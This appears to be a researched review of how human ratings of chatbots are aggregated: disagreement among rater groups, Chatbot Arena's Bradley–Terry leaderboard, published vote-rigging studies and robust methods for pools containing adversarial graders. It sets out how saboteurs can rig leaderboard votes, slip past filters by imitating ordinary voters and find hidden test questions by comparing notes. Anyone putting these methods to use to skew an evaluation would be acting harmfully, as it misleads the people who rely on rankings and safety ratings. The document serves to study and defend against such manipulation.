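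The simulation suits this model because all members of a group share one opinion whenever they answer seriously. Members of the DICES groups are far from sharing one opinion. On real data, the method helped a classifier predict each group's ratings of politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

It also needs enough graders from each group. If a group makes up 20% of the pool, about a third of randomly assigned five-person panels contain none of its members. In the simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority was 30% of the pool, but more than 15 were needed when it was 10%.

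### Reporting the distribution, and what bad graders do to it

An evaluator can report that 20% of graders considered a reply unsafe, and if possible who those graders were, instead of choosing a single label. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 papers and find that researchers are moving from predicting one label towards predicting individual graders' answers and, more recently, the whole distribution of answers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes majority vote as a site of discrimination and adds that projects aiming for high agreement scores have a reason to drop graders who disagree with the majority.

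Keeping every disagreement also keeps ratings from saboteurs and careless graders, but the damage they can do to the reported distribution is limited. If 20% of ratings are "unsafe" and up to 10% of all ratings come from bad graders, then between 11% and 22% of honest ratings are "unsafe". If up to 20% come from bad graders, the honest share could be anywhere from zero to 25%. At the shares of bad ratings typical of online platforms, a small minority of "unsafe" ratings may therefore include none from honest graders.

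Developers still have to decide whether to release a system, and protecting minorities makes that decision easier to sabotage. If a developer blocks any reply that 15% of graders call unsafe, a minority of that size can veto a reply, but so can the same number of saboteurs. The breakdown point for blocking a safe reply falls from one half to 15%. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to those of the majority, which would make safe replies even easier to block. Because these rules can only make a reply unsafe, the strictest group would always prevail and a lenient one would have no influence.

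### Telling dissent from carelessness and sabotage

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work, and their own screening of graders shows the difficulty. They looked for graders who were suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but Homan and colleagues report that unusually frequent disagreement was also a warning sign, followed by a manual check. The screening removed 14 of 61 men and only 5 of 62 women. The men may have been more careless, or some may have had unpopular opinions.

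In 2025, Fleisig and colleagues tested three automatic filters against these 19 removals and found that the filters often discarded dissenters instead of spammers. Removing the lowest-scoring 2–4% of graders worked best. Beyond about 5%, the average ratings moved away from those of the graders the original screen had kept. The filters were much better at catching simulated graders who answered at random than those who always gave the most common answer, since graders who give that answer agree with many honest people. If the original screen mistook some dissenters for spammers, this test also counts them as spammers.

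Repeating items, as in the image ratings, avoids the problem, but the threshold must allow for some inconsistency from honest graders. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) in which people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Someone who ignores the text and says "unsafe" at random a third of the time would match their earlier answer on 56% of repeats. If honest graders match on 75%, repeating 20 items and dropping everyone with fewer than 13 matches would remove 10% of honest graders and keep 27% of random ones. With 100 repeats, a suitable threshold would reduce both errors to about 2%.

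A grader who always clicks "unsafe" would pass a consistency check, so a project also needs control items on which people with different values should agree, such as small talk or a plain refusal to help with a crime. A grader with strong views on racism will still rate a restaurant recommendation as safe.

Looking for groups of like-minded graders is less useful against sabotage. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters graders by how often they agree, so it can model minority views without demographic data. But colluders would also form a very cohesive cluster. Self-reported demographics don't solve this, since saboteurs can lie about them.

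A better way to tell a sincerely strict grader from a saboteur is to check whether the grader's strictness depends on the content of a reply or on which chatbot wrote it. An evaluator can compare the grader's ratings of similar replies from different chatbots or, if graders can see the chatbots' names, attribute the same text to several of them. A grader offended by a demeaning joke should object to it whichever chatbot tells it, while a saboteur would object only when the targeted chatbot tells it.

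## Chatbot leaderboards built from pairwise votes

Strict and lenient graders distort results much less when evaluators ask for comparisons instead of ratings. The best-known evaluation of this kind, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots, and votes for the better answer or a tie. The site then reveals the chatbots' names. By mid-2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

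Usually only one person judges each pair of answers, so no majority can outvote a bad grader on that pair. A statistical model then combines the votes from all pairs into one ranking of chatbots.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each chatbot a strength θ and sets the probability that A beats B at

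P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Only the difference in strength matters, and it equals the logarithm of A's odds of winning. Arena displays these differences on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a win rate of w corresponds to a gap of

400 × log₁₀(w/(1 − w)) points

Suppose A beats B twice as often as it loses to B, and B beats C three times as often as it loses to C. The rating gaps are 120 and 191 points, which puts A 311 points above C. The model then predicts that A would win six of every seven battles against C, even if the two have never met. If they have met and the votes don't match this prediction, the fitted ratings are a compromise that makes the full set of votes as probable as possible.

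The basic model cannot represent ties, so Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*.

### Why strictness cancels

A leaderboard built from pairwise votes doesn't need the severity corrections used for summary ratings, because a voter's severity lowers both answers' scores equally. One voter might give A's answer a 4 and B's a 3, while a stricter voter would give them a 3 and a 2, but both vote for A. If ρ is a voter's severity and q_A and q_B are the qualities of the answers, the voter compares q_A − ρ with q_B − ρ, and ρ cancels. Pairwise votes also avoid the upper limit of a rating scale, since a lenient voter who would give both answers a 5 can still say which is better.

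Voters' strictness affects the results mainly through ties. A strict voter may call two mediocre answers a tie because both are equally bad, and a lenient voter may do so because both are good enough. If A wins 70% of the votes that pick a winner, it ranks above B either way, but its lead is 131 points when 10% of all votes are ties and 100 points when 30% are.

Pairwise votes don't measure absolute quality. If voters find both answers unsafe, their votes show only which one they prefer, so a developer can't use the ratings to check whether a chatbot meets a fixed standard. A voter's strictness cancels out only if it applies equally to both answers. If a voter is strict only with one chatbot's style, the vote is biased against that chatbot.

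### Reversed, random and one-sided votes

Adversarial votes do not cancel. Suppose honest voters prefer A to B with probability w, and a share e of the votes comes from people who always choose the opposite of what an honest voter would. A then wins (1 − e)w of the votes through honest voters and e(1 − w) through the others, so its win rate is

(1 − e)w + e(1 − w) = w + e(1 − 2w)

For w = 0.7, the win rate falls to 66% if 10% of votes are reversed, 62% if 20% are, and 54% if 40% are. The table compares the resulting rating gaps with those from two other kinds of bad vote.

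| Share of bad votes | A's lead, reversed votes | A's lead, random votes | A's lead, votes always for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 147 points | 147 points | 147 points |
| 10% | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| 20% | 85 | 115 | 42 |
| 40% | 28 | 85 | −56 |

When honest voters favor model A, reversing a fraction e of the votes multiplies A's margin over 50% by 1 − 2e, so A stays ahead until half of the votes are reversed. Replacing the same fraction with random votes lowers A's win rate by half as much, because on average half of the random votes match the vote an honest voter would have cast.

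People who always vote for B do the most damage. They put B ahead once their share of voters exceeds (w − 0.5)/w, where w is A's share of honest votes. That threshold is 29% here, but chatbots near the top of a leaderboard are often much closer. If A wins only 51% of honest votes, which is a lead of 7 rating points, a 2% share is enough.

### Ten percent bad votes on real data

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested the effects of random and one-sided votes using about 55,000 real Arena votes covering 64 chatbots. They treated the published votes as the truth and tracked three of the chatbots. In one experiment, they gave 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes random labels, as if apathetic visitors had cast them. In the other, the same shares of votes favored the tracked chatbot.

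| Chatbot | Original rank | Rank with 10% random votes | Rank with 10% adversarial votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 41 | 29 |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum change of five places for both random and adversarial votes. That is correct for random votes, which moved one chatbot up and another down, but 10% adversarial votes moved all three up, by 4, 11 and 7 places.

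Chance probably explains part of the change in rankings under random votes. Llama-2-13b lost two places when 5% of votes were random and gained five when 10% were. The three chatbots together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, an average of fewer than about 1,900 votes each, so small chance differences could change their ranks.

Random votes can also systematically reorder chatbots that have faced different opponents. Suppose P beats R in 95% of battles, Q beats S in 80%, S beats R in 80%, and no other pairs meet. P is then 512 points above R, and Q is 482 above R. If 10% of votes are random, P's lead over R falls to 392 points and Q's to 420, which puts Q first. This happens because the random votes shrink P's one large gap by more than they shrink the two smaller gaps between Q and R combined.

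### How many votes it takes to move a chatbot

Two studies from January 2025 used copies of Arena's records with about 1.7 million votes to estimate how many bad votes it would take to change a chatbot's rank. Neither study cast bad votes on the live site. One of them, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), came from a team at Google and four universities. The last column below gives the bad votes as a share of all the chatbot's votes, including the bad ones.

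| Change in rank | Bad votes needed | Share of the chatbot's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 322 | 0.7% |
| 2 to 1 | 696 | 3.4% |
| 5 to 1 | 3,127 | 6.2% |
| 129 to 128 | 126 | 4.9% |
| 129 to 125 | 381 | 13.5% |

Low-ranked chatbots needed fewer bad votes because they had fewer votes in total, but the bad votes made up a larger share of that total. Even 3,127 bad votes are less than 0.2% of all votes on the leaderboard, so the share of bad votes across the whole site is a poor guide to the risk for one chatbot.

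The team concluded that moving a chatbot by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of its own results exceed that number. A rise from fourth to third place took 1,236 votes, and a fall from third to fourth took 3,125. The chatbot that fell had more than 77,000 votes, which made its rating hard to move.

The other study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), found that hundreds of rigged votes could be enough to raise a chatbot's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, the most effective attacks raised a chatbot by about ten places on average. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. The two studies' vote totals are not directly comparable, because the Google-led team counted only battles in which the attacker deliberately favored or opposed the chosen chatbot.

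### How well the defences worked

When the Google-led team published its study, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. It already limited the number of votes, screened for bots and looked for suspicious users. But the bot checks did not stop an automated test that Zhao and colleagues ran on the live site in October 2024. The researchers voted only for ties to avoid helping any chatbot.

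The Google-led team measured defences mainly by how much they raise the cost of an attack, which it estimated at about $440 with no defences. Rejecting or discounting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 for every prompt an attacker submits. Moving from fifth to fourth place took about 18,000 prompts in the simulation, so this rule alone would raise the cost to about $40,000. The rule may be less effective against a developer promoting its own chatbot.

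Limits on each account work similarly. If an account could submit 50 prompts a day, the same attack would need 360 accounts for one day, or one account for almost a year. Requiring a login makes extra accounts harder to obtain, but it may also change how honest people use the site, since they would no longer be anonymous.

Both teams tested filters that compare a user's votes with those of ordinary voters. The filters caught crude attacks but missed attackers who otherwise voted much like everyone else. In Min and colleagues' test, detection fell to 20% after attackers added some ordinary votes, which reduced their gain in rank by less than 15%. The Google-led team found that adding a little noise to the published ratings made attackers who imitated ordinary voters easier to catch, but more noise also put more chatbots in the wrong place on the public leaderboard.

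Min and colleagues also tried suspending users who repeated the same vote many times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack, even when the limit was 100 repeats, but attackers could avoid suspension by varying their votes.

The last defence ignored any vote for a chatbot if the existing ratings gave its opponent more than a 70% chance of winning. The two strongest attacks still moved their target up six or seven places, compared with nine or ten when the threshold was 90%.

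This filter also distorts the results of honest voting. If A beats B in 80% of battles, the filter deletes every vote for B and leaves A with a win rate of 100%. A rating that is too low would be hard to correct, because the chatbot's wins against highly rated opponents would not count.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Close rankings can depend on very few votes even if nobody is cheating. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change. The search can miss smaller sets, so the leader may depend on even fewer votes than they found.

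| Source of the votes | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human graders | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4. In the Bradley–Terry model, a defeat lowers a chatbot's rating in proportion to its predicted probability of winning. A loss to an equal opponent counts 0.5, and a loss when the chatbot had a 90% chance of winning counts 0.9, so unexpected defeats have the most influence.

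This is a worst case, because the two votes were chosen with full knowledge of the results. Removing two votes at random would almost never change anything, and two versions of the same chatbot may be so close that their order hardly matters. But a reader who sees only the ranks would not know that the top two were practically tied.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts graded answers to carefully designed questions. It also compares only six chatbots, so the top chatbots' scores may have been farther apart.

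### Ranking methods that allow for bad voters

If a known share e of votes is exactly reversed, an evaluator can undo the damage. Solving the earlier formula for the honest win rate gives

w = (observed win rate − e)/(1 − 2e)

With 20% of votes reversed and an observed win rate of 62%, this correction recovers the original 70%. But dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies random error, so keeping the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many votes when 20% are reversed and 25 times as many when 40% are.

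*Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) studies a model of this type, with one group of faithful voters and one of adversaries. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) criticises its assumption that adversaries always vote the opposite way from honest people. That assumption is clearly wrong for someone who supports a single chatbot, and the formula above would apply its correction to the wrong votes.

Another approach is to estimate each voter's reliability, as the Dawid–Skene model does for labels. *am-ELO* (2025) estimates voters' abilities together with the chatbots' ratings, then drops voters whose ability is negative or very low. It works best for voters with long records, which most users of a site like 3D Arena don't have. An ability score also reflects a voter's whole record, so it may miss a voter who is biased about only one chatbot.

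*CURATRON* (2024) tries to recover the ranking from a table of pairwise results in which some entries are corrupt. It compares its method with ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting and two other rules as the share of corrupt entries grows. Because the method assumes that corrupt entries are sparse, it is better suited to manipulation of a few pairs than to random voting, which affects every pair a little.

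*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calculates how many bad votes each claim about a ranking can withstand, without changing the ranking itself. The method treats the votes on a pair of chatbots, A and B, as a series of bets that A is better. In a simple version, the bettor's money grows by 10% with each vote for A and shrinks by 10% with each vote for B. If A is not better and all votes are honest, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. The further it grows beyond that, the more bad votes the claim that A is better can withstand.

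Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes. The bettor's money is then worth

1.1⁶⁰⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3.4 million

times the original stake, or about 170,000 times the twentyfold threshold. A forged vote for A can multiply the money by at most 1.1, and 1.1¹²⁶ is just under 170,000, so the claim that A is better withstands 126 forged votes. Changing an existing vote from B to A does more damage, because it replaces a factor of 0.9 with one of 1.1. The claim withstands only 60 of those.

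In Khosravi and Huo's analysis of 1.8 million real Arena votes, the order of clearly separated chatbots held up against about 2,000 forged votes. When they made claims about all pairs at once, however, they could not certify that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming every vote was honest. In their simulated attacks, a few hundred bad votes were enough to make standard confidence intervals support a false order, while their certificates remained valid.

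### Arena's safeguards in 2026

Arena has strengthened its filters since these attack studies. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns in September 2025. In January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a chatbot's identity, and the rankings changed little. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos.

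In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. In these battles, voters favored the answer on the left, and chatbots had an advantage if a chatbot from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each of these new biases to the Bradley–Terry model. Such a term can correct for a bias that many voters share, but not for one voter's loyalty to a particular chatbot.

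Developers can also influence rankings even when votes are honest. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta reached second place in 2025 with a version of Llama 4 that differed from its public release. An outside audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that one developer had privately tested 27 variants before releasing a model. Arena disputed parts of the audit. If a developer tested 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, picking the best would add about 22 points to its score by chance.

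Arena still allows developers to test several variants privately. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously keeps a preliminary score until it has collected enough new votes after its release. This should remove most of the points it gained by luck. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its official release must also confirm in writing that it will release that same version.

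The incentive to cheat has probably grown with Arena's influence. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The large total number of votes does little to protect new chatbots' ratings from manipulation, because Arena can list a model after only 1,000 votes. If 100 of those votes go to a chatbot regardless of the answers, and it wins half of the rest, its win rate rises from 50% to 55% and its rating rises by 35 points.

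## Ranking items when more than half of the graders are unreliable

Majority vote, the median and the Dawid–Skene model can all fail completely when bad graders outnumber honest ones and agree with one another. This could happen on any site where one person can open many accounts. A better formula for merging the ratings can't solve the problem without outside information, though a small amount is sometimes enough.

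### Why ratings alone are not enough

Suppose four people rate one answer from each of two chatbots, A and B.

| | A's answer | B's answer | If A's answer is better | If B's answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 5 | 1 | Honest | Bad |
| Grader 2 | 5 | 1 | Honest | Bad |
| Grader 3 | 1 | 5 | Bad | Honest |
| Grader 4 | 1 | 5 | Bad | Honest |

The ratings are the same whichever answer is better, so any rule that uses only the ratings will be wrong in one of the two cases.

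The argument works only if at least half of the graders are bad. With three honest graders and one bad one, the reversed explanation would require three bad graders. An evaluator who knows that most graders are honest could rule it out. If six of ten graders are bad, four of them can imitate the four honest ones, and the other two can do as they like.

The bad graders must also be free to coordinate. They don't need to see anyone else's ratings, because they can judge each answer sincerely and then report the opposite. The mistakes they make in judging help them pass for honest graders, who make mistakes at the same rate.

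Finally, the evaluator must know nothing else about the graders or the answers. Collecting more ratings would only enlarge the same two groups. Knowing how many answers are good doesn't help either, because, as Steinhardt and colleagues point out, bad graders can copy the honest graders' pattern onto different answers. If 10% of the answers are excellent, the bad graders can praise a different 10%.

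Every way around the problem gives up one of these premises.

| Premise | Assumption that replaces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the graders may be bad | Most graders are honest | Dawid–Skene, starting from the majority vote |
| Bad graders can coordinate | Bad graders answer independently at random | The correlation screen that caught scrambled image ratings |
| The evaluator has only the ratings | The evaluator knows one decent grader, or rates some items personally | The next two methods |

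### One grader who beats chance

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on online comments. Its method requires the evaluator to identify one person who is right more than half the time, but the evaluator does not need to know how accurate that person is.

For each pair of comments, the method counts how many graders gave both the same vote and how many gave them different votes. Two good comments tend to get matching votes, and so do two bad ones, even from graders who are always wrong, because they reject both good comments and approve both bad ones. The method can therefore use the counts to divide the comments into two groups, but it needs the known grader's votes to identify the good group. If this grader is right 80% of the time and the division is correct, 11 votes identify the good group with a probability of about 99%.

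The method can work when most graders lie independently, but not when most collude. Suppose the honest graders are right 80% of the time, and the colluders flip one coin per comment and all vote the same way. By the paper's measure of competence, (2p − 1)², each honest grader adds 0.36 to the correct division of the comments, while each colluder adds 1 to a meaningless one. The meaningless division outweighs the correct one once colluders make up about 26% of the pool. The known grader can then only choose between two equally useless labellings. Ghosh and colleagues accordingly claim protection only when colluders are a small fraction of the graders.

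### Finding the best items with a reliable minority

Steinhardt and colleagues allow most graders to collude and to know exactly how the reliable graders behave. They aim to find a set of items, such as a top 10%, whose average quality is close to that of the true top 10%. An evaluator who also wants scores can then rate a few items from each quality level.

The reliable graders must err independently and broadly agree with the evaluator about which items are better. If the evaluator's true ratings of two items are r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the higher, and a reliable grader's expected ratings are a₁ and a₂, then the condition is

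r₁ − r₂ ≤ L(a₁ − a₂) + ε₀

All ratings run from 0 to 1. L describes how much the grader compresses differences, and ε₀ is the largest difference they may miss entirely. A grader who is strict by a constant amount has L = 1, because differences stay the same. One who halves every score has L = 2. If items are either good or bad and a grader labels 60% of them correctly, L is 5, because the average ratings of good and bad items differ by 0.2.

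Because the scale stops at 1, a lenient grader who adds 0.3 to every score can't distinguish an item worth 0.7 from one worth 1. For this grader, ε₀ must be at least 0.3, and the guarantee weakens by the same amount.

The method groups graders who seem to favour the same items, but it can't do so by comparing them in pairs. If each grader rates 50 of 100,000 items, about 97.5% of pairs have no item in common. Instead, the algorithm constructs a table M with one row per grader and one column per item. Each entry, between 0 and 1, indicates how strongly the item belongs on that grader's list of best items. The algorithm chooses the entries that maximise

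Σ (rating given by grader i to item j) × Mᵢⱼ

counting missing ratings as zero, subject to two limits.

One limit is on the sum of each row. If the evaluator wants the best 10% of items, each row may add up to at most 10% of the number of items. Without this limit, spammers who praise half of all items would have more influence than honest graders who praise only a tenth.

The other limit is on the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which tends to be small when many rows are alike. This limit makes the algorithm fill gaps in one grader's list with the choices of similar graders. Reliable graders have nearly the same list, so their rows fit easily within the limit. But colluders can also submit lists that match one another just as closely. If 20% of graders are reliable, the other 80% can form four groups, each as large as the reliable group and praising different items,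 so the limit has to be loose enough to allow all five lists.

To identify the right list, the evaluator rates a random sample of items after the graders have finished. The algorithm scores each grader's list by the ratings of the sampled items on it. With 1,000 items, five lists of 200 and a sample of 50, about ten sampled items fall on each list. The algorithm then keeps as many of the highest-scoring lists as there are reliable graders and averages them to choose the final set.

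### How many ratings the guarantee requires

Let α be the share of reliable graders, β the share of items to select, and ε the permitted loss in average quality. Suppose there are as many graders as items, and the reliable graders' expected ratings match the evaluator's. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the method succeeds with a probability of at least 99% if, apart from constant factors, each grader rates

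1/(βα³ε⁴)

items and the evaluator rates

log(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

| Change | Ratings per grader | Ratings by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many reliable graders | 8 times as many | Slightly more |
| Half the permitted loss | 16 times as many | Just over 4 times as many |
| Select 5% of items instead of 10% | Twice as many | Just over twice as many |

The evaluator's workload doesn't depend on the number of items because the ratings only have to measure the average quality of each list. An opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country for the same reason. Measuring an average to within ε takes about 1/ε² ratings. Only a share β of the sample falls on any one list, which explains the β in the formula. The work per grader stays constant only if the number of graders grows in proportion to the number of items.

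The constant amounts can still be very large. For α = 0.4, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 1.6 million ratings per grader and 5,500 by the evaluator, ignoring the unknown constants. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per grader can probably be reduced, and the formula they hope for would give about 900. They show that the evaluator's number is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β. The paper contains no experiments, so it's unclear how many ratings would be enough in practice.

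An evaluator who can rate 5,500 answers has little need for a crowd to compare a few chatbots. If the ratings of a chatbot's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, the evaluator can estimate the chatbot's average rating with a standard error of 0.015 by rating 400 answers. The method makes more sense for selecting the best items from a huge collection, such as a pool of possible training data.

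*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) later extended the approach to other learning problems. Its algorithm produces a list of m candidate answers, and the evaluator needs roughly log m verified data points to choose one. *A Data Prism* (2017) extended it to pools with far more graders than items, where the number of verified items needed again doesn't grow with the collection.

### Guarantees when most graders are honest

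Without any trusted ratings, an evaluator can tolerate at most just under half of the graders being bad. The method in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) comes close to this limit for tasks with two labels. It needs at least n/2 + 2 of the n graders to be right more than half the time, each with an error rate that stays the same across items. The others may collude in any way. A pool of 100 can therefore include 48 bad graders and a pool of ten can include three, but a pool of five can't include any.

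Their method looks for graders who agree more or less often than their error rates would predict. If two graders have error rates e₁ and e₂, they agree with probability

1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂ + 2c

where c is the covariance of their errors, which measures how far their mistakes depend on the same items. Two people who flip separate coins agree half the time. If they share one coin they always agree, and c is 0.25. For an honest grader, c is zero with everyone else. The method therefore looks for error rates that give at least n/2 + 2 graders a covariance of zero with the whole pool.

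Only one solution can meet this condition, because any two groups of the required size share at least four graders, and three are enough to determine the error rates. When exactly half of the graders are honest, Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case with two solutions, and a different half of the graders looks honest in each. Every grader is right more than half the time in both solutions, so ruling out graders who are usually wrong wouldn't show which solution is correct.

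The guaranteed bound on the error in graders' estimated error rates shrinks only with the fourth root of the error in the measured agreement rates, so halving the bound takes about 256 times as many shared items. Kleindessner and Awasthi report that their method clearly outperformed existing ones in experiments with adversaries, so it may do much better than the bound suggests.

Even when most graders are honest, bad graders can corrupt the results if they can choose which items to label. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) proves that majority vote and Dawid–Skene can then be wrong on every item. For example, suppose 1,000 honest graders each label five of 1,000 items, and every item gets five correct labels. Six adversaries who label all 1,000 items incorrectly would outvote the honest graders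 on every item, although they make up only 0.6% of the pool.

The paper's solution is an algorithm that gives one penalty to a grader on each side of every disputed item, spreading the penalties as evenly as possible. In the example, the honest graders get one penalty each, while the six adversaries get about 167 each. The algorithm then chooses the label whose penalised grader has fewer penalties, and is right on every item. Like Ma and Olshevsky's trimming method, it stops a few graders from gaining influence by labelling every item.

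Removing suspicious graders can't prevent all damage. If each item has five honest labels, 100 adversaries can pick 20 items that were labeled by at most 100 honest graders in total. The adversaries then copy those graders' labels, but reverse them on the 20 items. No rule that relies only on the labels can do better than guess on those items, so it will get about ten of them wrong. Still, on five real datasets, removing up to ten suspicious graders improved the accuracy of six aggregation rules by 9.8% on average.

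*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a spectral method that aims to work even when more than half of the graders are adversaries. The method starts with a table of how often each pair of graders agrees. Honest graders' rows follow a simple pattern determined by their confusion matrices, and the method uses this pattern to divide the graders into two groups. The evaluator then uses one trusted grader to identify the honest group, or assumes that the larger group is honest. The method requires more than K² honest graders, where K is the number of labels. With three labels and 60 graders, up to 50 could in principle be adversaries.

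In a simulation of that size, the adversaries all gave the same wrong label on half of the items and the correct label on the rest. Dawid–Skene's accuracy quickly fell to about 50% as the share of adversaries grew, while the new method with one trusted grader beat its rivals for most of the shares tested. The new method had more trouble when adversaries made ordinary errors on the items they weren't attacking. If they attacked only a few items, it put all graders in one group and detected no adversaries. Traganitis and Giannakis leave the theoretical analysis to future work, so their method, unlike the other two compared here, has no proven guarantee.

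### Dropping the highest and lowest ratings

All these methods need graders who have rated many items. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study the case of a single item and at most k bad graders. For yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0, they recommend a trimmed mean, which drops the k lowest and k highest ratings and averages the rest. If seven of ten graders call a reply safe and up to two may be bad, the result is (7 − 2)/(10 − 4) ≈ 0.83. If eight call it safe, the result is 1.

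Guo and Kong prove that no rule has a lower worst-case error, measured by absolute distance from the truth, as long as the share of bad graders is below a limit. The limit depends on how accurate the honest graders are and how common each answer is. If honest graders are right 80% of the time and both answers are equally common, the limit is 37.5%.

| Share of bad graders | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
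| 0% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 |

When 37.5% of the graders are bad, the panel's grades are no more useful than a guess, and above that share the best rule ignores them. The threshold is well below one half because Guo and Kong allow honest graders' mistakes to coincide in the most harmful way. For the same reason, the error is 0.20 even without bad graders, which is no better than one honest grader's, and a larger panel doesn't reduce it.

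The evaluator has to estimate k, but a moderate mistake does limited harm. With 20 bad graders among 100, dropping 10 or 30 ratings from each end instead of 20 raises the worst-case error from 0.27 to about 0.32. These figures were calculated directly from the worst case, because the formula printed in the paper would make dropping 10 safer than dropping 20, which contradicts the proof that 20 is optimal. When Guo and Kong combined the answers of 100 image classifiers with added adversaries, a randomised version of the rule and majority vote were both right about 96% of the time. Majority vote may therefore be good enough when honest graders are accurate and their errors vary.

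### Hidden test questions and expert checks

An evaluator can have an expert grade 50 items, mix them with ordinary items as hidden test questions, and drop graders who get too many of them wrong. Because this tests each grader separately, it can work even when most of the pool is bad. But a bad grader who recognises the test questions can answer them honestly and deliberately misgrade the rest.

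Suppose a project gives each grader ten test questions with two possible answers each and requires at least eight correct answers. An honest grader who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing. The table shows the chances of passing for an adversary who answers correctly only when they recognise a test question.

| Test questions the adversary recognises | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
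| None | 0% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 68% |
| All | 100% |

Colluders can find the test questions by comparing notes, because many more graders see each test question than each ordinary item. Suppose 500 graders each label 100 of 10,000 ordinary items and ten of the 50 test questions. If 30 of them collude and list the items that at least four of them have seen, the list will contain about 44 test questions and two ordinary items. Anchor items used to correct for graders' severity have the same weakness.

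Bad graders can sometimes pass test questions without recognising them. Jagabathula and colleagues mention workers who label the first few items accurately and the rest at random, which would defeat a test given only at the start. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* describes adversaries who answer some tasks reliably to look like normal workers, but give wrong answers on the tasks they target.

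If the expert instead grades a random sample after everyone has finished, as in Steinhardt and colleagues' method, graders cannot prepare for the check. But a sample of 50 items out of 10,000 provides little information about any individual, because a grader who labelled 100 items will have labelled only half a sampled item on average. A group of 100 such graders will have about 50 labels on sampled items, which is enough to judge the group, though the evaluator first has to sort the graders into the right groups. The expert would have to grade 1,000 items to get an average of ten checks per grader.

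A random sample also tends to miss attacks on a few items. If bad graders target 1% of the collection, a sample of 50 items contains none of the targets 61% of the time, and a sample needs about 300 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Ghosh and colleagues note that people who want to change the result for one item benefit from rating everything else accurately, because this earns them trust. An evaluator who suspects a campaign to promote one chatbot should therefore have the expert check that chatbot's answers in particular.

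The result also depends on which expert supplies the trusted ratings. When several groups of graders each have a consistent standard, these ratings select the group that agrees with the expert, and graders who sincerely disagree lose their influence along with the dishonest ones. A different expert might favour a different group, as the gap between the experts and the crowd in DICES-350 suggests.
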